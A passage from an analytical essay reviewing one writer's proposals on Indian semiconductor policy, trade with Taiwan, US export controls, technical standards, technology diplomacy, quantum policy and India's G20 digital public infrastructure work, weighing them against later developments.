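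His last recommendation was that India promote open technology by supporting royalty-free technical standards, a subject he had written about before, and by helping to fund open hardware such as RISC-V and open alternatives to American EDA software. This is the one proposal that would reduce India's exposure to American controls, because India could use these technologies without licences that Washington could cancel. It would take a long time, and India would still have to buy chipmaking machines from a few foreign companies.

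Together, the recommendations would have India design, make and package chips and write standards for them. Gargeyas ends by urging India to specialise in "a specific area of the supply chain" but does not say which. More than three years later, NITI Aayog's *Future of India Semiconductor Industry* (2026) gave similar advice, saying India should pick a few priorities and "go deep". Its candidates included design, advanced packaging and compound semiconductors.

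### Taiwan and trade policy

The proposals for Taiwan come from a chapter that Gargeyas and Kotasthane had published in *Complement to Succeed* in February 2022. The chapter is more specific than the brief. Taiwan's contract manufacturers had more orders than they could fill and were starting to build abroad. India could not compete with the United States, Europe and Japan for leading-edge fabs, so Gargeyas and Kotasthane suggested plants at around 65 nm for analogue chips, where a failure would cost less.

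*Complement to Succeed* finds "a lot more promise" in packaging, because India has plenty of workers for it and the plants are cheaper than fabs. The chapter names two Taiwanese packaging companies, ASE and Powertech, as possible investors. It also calls for faster visas, fewer restrictions on capital, joint research centres and lower duties on chipmaking equipment.

The brief's boldest idea was to bring Taiwan into the Quad initiative, which would have given the group the chip manufacturer it lacked. None of the four governments has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and China would have objected strongly. The brief doesn't discuss either problem or include the idea in its recommendations.

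The trade-policy paper that Kotasthane and Gargeyas published that May was mainly about tariffs. They argued that subsidies often fail to make an industry grow, and that Taiwan and Japan had succeeded because of relatively open markets and agreements to transfer technology. Kotasthane (2025) returned to tariffs in *Why no country can be 'aatmanirbhar' in semiconductor sector* (*aatmanirbhar* is Hindi for "self-reliant"). A packaging plant has to import its wafers and materials, so high Indian duties raise its costs above those of foreign competitors. The Global Taiwan Institute (2024) lists tariffs on electronic components among Taiwanese companies' reasons for hesitating over India, along with complicated labour laws and a lack of experienced engineers.

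This part of the argument has held up well, but the history behind it is more doubtful. Sandeep Bhardwaj, a researcher on Asian international history, argues in *Geopolitical Limits of India's Semiconductor Ambitions* (The India Forum, 2024) that the chip trade has never followed free-trade principles. The United States helped Japan, South Korea and Taiwan build electronics industries because they were Cold War allies, and in 1967 it sent a mission to Taiwan to encourage American companies to share technology. When Japan became too strong a competitor, the United States threatened a trade war, and in 1986 it made Japan limit its exports and promise foreign chipmakers up to a fifth of its home market.

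If Bhardwaj is right, open markets helped these countries only because the United States had already decided to let them in. In that case, lower tariffs would still help an Indian packaging plant but would not persuade Washington to share its best technology.

### How much room India has

Bhardwaj sees four limits on India's ambitions. First, the United States wants chip production to leave China but has little preference about where it goes. By late 2024 it had signed partnerships under its chip supply-chain fund with seven other countries, including Vietnam, Mexico and the Philippines. Second, India is not a US treaty ally and remains close to Russia, so American officials would be uneasy about sending it advanced technology. Third, India's border dispute with China keeps out Chinese investment that Malaysia, for example, can accept. Fourth, India has weak trade ties with East Asia, where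 most of the industry is, and in 2019 it refused to join the region's large free-trade agreement.

Bhardwaj thinks India can package chips despite these limits, but that they start to matter when it tries to move up to advanced fabrication. He thinks India can change only the last one, and he recommends closer ties with East Asia. He and Gargeyas therefore agree that chip policy depends on diplomacy, but they disagree about how far diplomacy can take a country that wants to stay outside the American alliance system. Bhardwaj has the better argument on that question, because Gargeyas treats the members of an alliance as roughly equal partners with different skills, even though the United States can cut off any of the others and India can't do the same to it.

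In January 2025, for example, the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion rules, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The rules exempted close allies, including Japan and Australia, leaving India as the only Quad member to face a cap. The Takshashila Institution published an article on whether India would be unable to get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs. India's public computing scheme alone had about 38,000 by the end of that year. The Trump administration repealed the rules in May 2025, before they took effect.

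### Alliances and controls since 2022

Gargeyas reported "negligible movement" on the Quad initiative in the fifteen months after its launch. The initiative made a little progress in September 2024, when the Quad's leaders welcomed an agreement on a contingency network through which members would cooperate on disruptions to chip supply chains. This resembles the early-warning part of the original plan. No joint fund or shared fabs appear to have followed.

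India has since worked with the United States on chips mostly through other channels. In February 2025, Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched the TRUST initiative, which covers supply chains for semiconductors and critical minerals, though the Carnegie Endowment says their joint statement contains few objectives for chips. A year later, India joined Pax Silica, a newer American-led group for AI and chip supply chains. France and Italy are not members, although they share a major chipmaker, STMicroelectronics. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concludes that political alignment with the United States matters more for membership than technical strength.

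India's entry shows that a country can join the group without a defence treaty, which supports Gargeyas's case. The value of membership is less clear. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* points out that chip plants are often five-to-ten-year investments, and that companies will hesitate while American tariffs stay unpredictable and trade deals with countries such as India remain unsigned. Telecomlive's *The silicon shackle* raises the opposite worry, that the group could work well enough to leave India dependent on the United States.

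Cooperation with Taiwan has produced the most visible result, Tata's Dholera fab with PSMC, which is close to what Gargeyas and Kotasthane had proposed, including the choice of older nodes. According to the Taipei Times (2026), Taiwan's flagship investments have gone to the United States and Japan, and India is a natural candidate for more only if it can fix its "execution deficit". India has made some progress on execution. Five of its 12 approved chip projects were in commercial production by September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026).

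In April 2025 the Trump administration tightened American export controls on China by blocking sales of the H20, a weaker AI chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. Three months later the administration said it would allow the sales again.

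## Technical standards, technology diplomacy and digital public infrastructure

Technical standards, like export controls, can give a country power over a technology. They are the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. Gargeyas was writing about them in late 2021, before most of his chip papers. He argued that India should help write standards instead of accepting what others had written, and he later expanded this into a general plan for using technology in diplomacy. His practical advice, such as sending more Indians to standards meetings, is sensible, but he tends to overrate what diplomats can do for a country with few companies making the relevant equipment.

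### How countries agree on a standard

Many international standards come from two organisations, ISO and the IEC, which covers electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies. A member proposes a new standard, and if enough others support it, a working group of experts writes a draft. A larger committee comments on the draft, and then the members vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

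A country has the most influence early, while a few experts decide what goes into the draft standard. The Bureau of Indian Standards, which represents India, can nominate those experts, propose subjects, comment at each stage, supply committee chairs and run secretariats.

Mobile network specifications, by contrast, come from 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations. Companies submit most of the technical proposals, and engineers from firms such as Huawei, Qualcomm and Nokia argue over them until they reach a consensus.

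Companies can usually ignore a standard, but their products may then not work with anyone else's. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

In *China's '2035 Standards' quest to dominate global standard-setting* (2023), published by the Hinrich Foundation, Gargeyas explained why states compete over setting technical standards. One reason is licensing income, because everyone who follows a standard that relies on a patented invention needs a licence. Chinese telecoms companies had paid large sums to foreign patent holders such as Qualcomm, and Huawei now collects fees on its own 5G patents. The other reason is that the company that developed the technology has a head start, since it already knows how to build it.

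Gargeyas overstates the case when he writes that the pace of innovation "rests with the entity controlling the standards process". Standards bodies generally ask patent holders to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Companies often go to court over what is fair, but the promise makes it harder for a patent holder to shut out its competitors.

Governments also compete for the top jobs. Arindrajit Basu, writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, called the 2022 election for head of the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, "fiercely contested". Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, beat a Russian former Huawei executive by 139 votes to 25.

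### China's standards plan

In October 2021 the Chinese leadership published its first full public strategy for standards, available in English as SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021). Three months later, Gargeyas and Pardhi (2022) concluded in *China's Technical Standardisation Framework* that China wanted standards to drive innovation and improve its industries at home, and to increase its influence in international organisations. They thought poor compatibility with other countries' technology, too many standards, and political resistance abroad could hinder the strategy.

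The two authors also wrote about the plan in *What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document?* (The Diplomat, 2022). They argued that licence fees would be a welcome new source of income for China because its exports had halved as a share of GDP over the previous decade. The fall was closer to a third, and much of it came from growth in the rest of the economy, so it is weak evidence that Chinese manufacturers needed rescuing.

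Gargeyas had been more alarmed in September 2021, before the plan came out. In *China's Standards 2035 Project Could Result in a Technological Cold War*, published in The Diplomat, he warned that China might form its own technological bloc by exporting its standards along with the roads, ports and networks it was building abroad under the Belt and Road Initiative. He thought Beijing's restrictions on its own citizens' internet use would make other countries reluctant to accept its rules.

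The published plan only partly supports that fear. It set a target of converting more than 85 per cent of international standards into Chinese ones by 2025, which is a strange goal for a government that wants a separate system. China could still adopt most existing standards while trying to control new ones, which seems closer to what Gargeyas and Pardhi found.

He also exaggerated China's position in 5G. The Hinrich article describes representatives of Huawei and ZTE as chairman and deputy chairman of 3GPP, but 3GPP has no single chairman. Each of its three main technical groups elects its own, and a Huawei engineer led one of them. Elsewhere Gargeyas credits China with "setting the majority of the 5G standards" and owning the most 5G patents. Companies declare which of their patents a standard needs, and nobody checks most of these declarations, so a large patent count doesn't prove control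 over the standards.

### What India should do about standards

In *Navigating the Geopolitics of International Technical Standards for India* (2021), Gargeyas recommended that India respond to this competition by improving how government bodies assess and recommend standards, taking a larger part in international organisations, and using its diplomatic ties to cooperate with other countries on standards.

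In *India Can Take Lessons From China's Technical Standardisation Strategy*, an opinion piece for The Quint, Gargeyas wrote that Indian policy was still "fixated on products and their quality" and paid too little attention to new fields such as AI and blockchain. China had changed its law in 2017 and 2018 to give companies and industry associations a formal role in writing standards. Gargeyas wanted India to do something similar, with training for businesses, a more open drafting process and stricter enforcement in critical technologies. He noted that China's reform had produced a flood of new standards, so he also wanted India to review proposals more carefully.

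India could learn from its recent experience with 5Gi, a national version of 5G that the Telecommunications Standards Development Society, India (TSDSI) had designed to give villages better coverage over long distances. According to Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, the ITU's acceptance of 5Gi as a 5G standard was a diplomatic success, but Indian network operators feared that it would need more expensive equipment and might not work with phones made for the rest of the world. 5Gi ceased to be a separate standard in January 2022, when 3GPP absorbed it into its own specifications.

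India's experience with 5Gi supports Gargeyas's advice to bring in companies early. It is less encouraging for his hopes about diplomacy, because India won the vote but couldn't get the industry to use the standard.

The government has since moved in the direction he suggested. The Department of Telecommunications (2026) offers start-ups and small firms up to 80 per cent of the cost of attending an international standards meeting, with a limit of ₹5 lakh (500,000 rupees) per person. It also supports 3GPP meetings in India and helps pay for TSDSI's membership of bodies such as the ITU. Many people in Indian telecoms wanted such help, so the scheme can't be attributed to his paper.

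### A plan for technology diplomacy

In *An Indian Approach to Technology Diplomacy*, Gargeyas asked how India could use technology to advance its interests abroad. He first distinguished technology diplomacy from science diplomacy, in which countries do research together. Several governments funding research into a replacement for silicon would be practising science diplomacy, while negotiating rules for the military use of chips would be technology diplomacy.

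India's foreign ministry had already set up divisions for cyber diplomacy and for new technologies in 2020, and it had science counsellors in Berlin, Moscow, Tokyo and Washington. Gargeyas thought the official science policies were mostly statements of vision, and doubted whether the government had the capacity to carry them out.

His plan has three principles. India should build on its strengths, work with other countries instead of seeking self-sufficiency, and learn from China.

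The best example of a strength is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money instantly between accounts at different banks. Gargeyas wanted other countries to adopt UPI, and thought it would be a "key diplomatic win" for India if it became a global standard. He wrote that France already accepted UPI, although the news report he cited said only that it would soon. French merchants began accepting it in 2024. His idea remains a good one. India now shares its public digital systems with developing countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*.

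His other example was medicine. India supplied about a fifth of the world's generic drugs and made around 3 billion vaccine doses a year, two-thirds of them for export. He praised its donations during the pandemic but criticised the government for asking others to waive their vaccine patents without opening up the technology behind its own vaccine, Covaxin. He left out the months in 2021 when India stopped most vaccine exports to deal with its own outbreak, which is a serious omission because countries that depend on a supplier want to know what will happen in an emergency.

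Gargeyas proposed that India write standards jointly with other democracies. He suggested doing this through the T-12, a group of twelve countries that remained a proposal and would include the United States, Japan, Germany and probably India. He also favoured open technologies, as he did for chips. *An Open Tech Strategy for India*, a 2023 working draft by Gupta, Gargeyas and seven colleagues, called for India to use open-source technology to become more independent and build up its workers' skills.

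The advice to learn from China is the least convincing part. Gargeyas wanted India to offer developing countries a cheap alternative to Chinese networks, with the Indian companies Airtel and Jio building 5G in Africa and Latin America. Airtel was already running networks in 14 African countries. But Airtel is an operator that buys its equipment from manufacturers, so it could win customers in Africa and still need Chinese hardware. Huawei's strength there comes from making that equipment cheaply, and Gargeyas put its share of the continent's 4G networks at almost 70 per cent.

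He is also inconsistent about why African governments chose Chinese technology. In one place he writes that China "coerced" them into using its technology and standards, and in another that they welcomed Chinese firms because of their low prices. If price was the main reason, warning these governments about surveillance will do little to help an Indian competitor that charges more.

His recommendations for the foreign ministry were more practical. He wanted a technology ambassador, a post that Denmark, France and Australia already had in some form, and more science counsellors with better technical training. He also called for lower barriers to trade in technology, and for a procedure to settle complaints about stolen intellectual property, so that foreign companies would be more willing to share what they know.

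### Quantum technology

In *Building India's Quantum Ecosystem*, Gargeyas and Bannerjee (2022) asked why India needed a national quantum policy and how it could build an industry. Quantum technologies use the behaviour of very small particles for computing, secure communication and precise measurement. They compared other countries' programmes, covered military uses, and argued for a coordinated national effort. They also called for urgent work on transparency, accountability and fair access.

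They wrote that India had a big budget "sanctioned" but an underdeveloped industry. The Takshashila Institution's *A Four-Point Action Plan for Quantum Technologies* reports that in 2020 the finance minister announced ₹8,000 crore over five years. It also reports that in July 2021 another minister told parliament that the programme had not received approval and that none of the money had been allocated in the first financial year.

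The government approved a National Quantum Mission in 2023, with ₹6,000 crore (about $750 million) over eight years. Per year, that is less than half of what was announced in 2020. Physics World's *India must boost investment in quantum technologies to become world leader* reports that the mission has since supported QpiAI, one of the start-ups in the AI hardware study, and that the mission's first report calls for more private investment.

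### The initiative with the United States

President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022. Gargeyas's first response, *For India-US Partnership on New Tech, China Is One of Many Challenges* in The Quint, was cautious. He noted that such agreements often look exciting on paper, and asked the two governments to concentrate on student fellowships, exchanges of scientists, and funded research in areas such as farming and climate change.

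Gargeyas was more hopeful after the first formal meeting of the US-India technology initiative, iCET, on 31 January 2023. Business leaders had met officials from both countries the day before, and the officials took particular note of their complaints about regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). In *How the US-India iCET Can Drive New Age Technology Diplomacy*, published by South Asian Voices, Gargeyas argued that two countries could agree more easily than a large group, and that putting their national security advisers in charge would focus attention on technology with both civilian and military uses. The initiative's plans included joint production of military equipment, a link between defence start-ups, a task force of universities, and work on chips, rare earths and open mobile networks.

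He called the meeting one of the first between two countries to deal only with technology, but India and the United States had set up the High Technology Cooperation Group two decades earlier. He also expected the initiative to help India "bypass the export control restrictions". It did make American officials more willing to discuss the restrictions, but India could not bypass them, as the Biden administration showed in January 2025 when it tried to cap India's purchases of AI chips.

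The initiative still achieved more than sceptics expected. In *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, Chaudhuri (2024) credits it with pushing India to deregulate and make decisions faster, and with changing how American officials approached export controls. It now continues as the TRUST initiative, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as the former iCET.

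### The G20 and digital public infrastructure

Gargeyas's work at India's IT ministry was closely related to his argument about UPI. India held the G20 presidency from December 2022 to November 2023, and the ministry led the Digital Economy Working Group, where officials negotiate digital policy. India made digital public infrastructure a priority, meaning shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, that support public and private services.

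The group's ministers met in Bengaluru in August 2023 and agreed on a common description of digital public infrastructure and a voluntary framework for building and governing it. The framework says that such systems should be secure and work with one another, and can use open standards. It does not require any country to adopt UPI or another Indian system.

G20 leaders welcomed the framework in New Delhi that September, along with India's plan for an online repository where countries could share their systems. They only "took note" of India's proposed One Future Alliance, which would help poorer countries pay for such systems and learn to run them. That diplomatic wording commits nobody to joining or providing money.

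The evidence for Gargeyas's part in the G20 agreement comes from his biographies. According to the Belfer Center, he helped formulate India's proposals, and according to DIAL, he was in "the core team that led the G20 consensus". Neither biography specifies which proposals he wrote or whether he took part in the negotiations. His influence is hard to judge because he was a fellow in a large ministry and the agreement needed the consent of every G20 government.

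### Plans at Harvard and DIAL

Neither biography lists a publication from the security research he planned at the Belfer Center or from his clean-energy work at DIAL. The DIAL project also covered digital public infrastructure and AI, so it would have combined his G20 work with an older interest in clean energy. In 2022, he had suggested that India build solar power abroad through the International Solar Alliance, which it founded with France.
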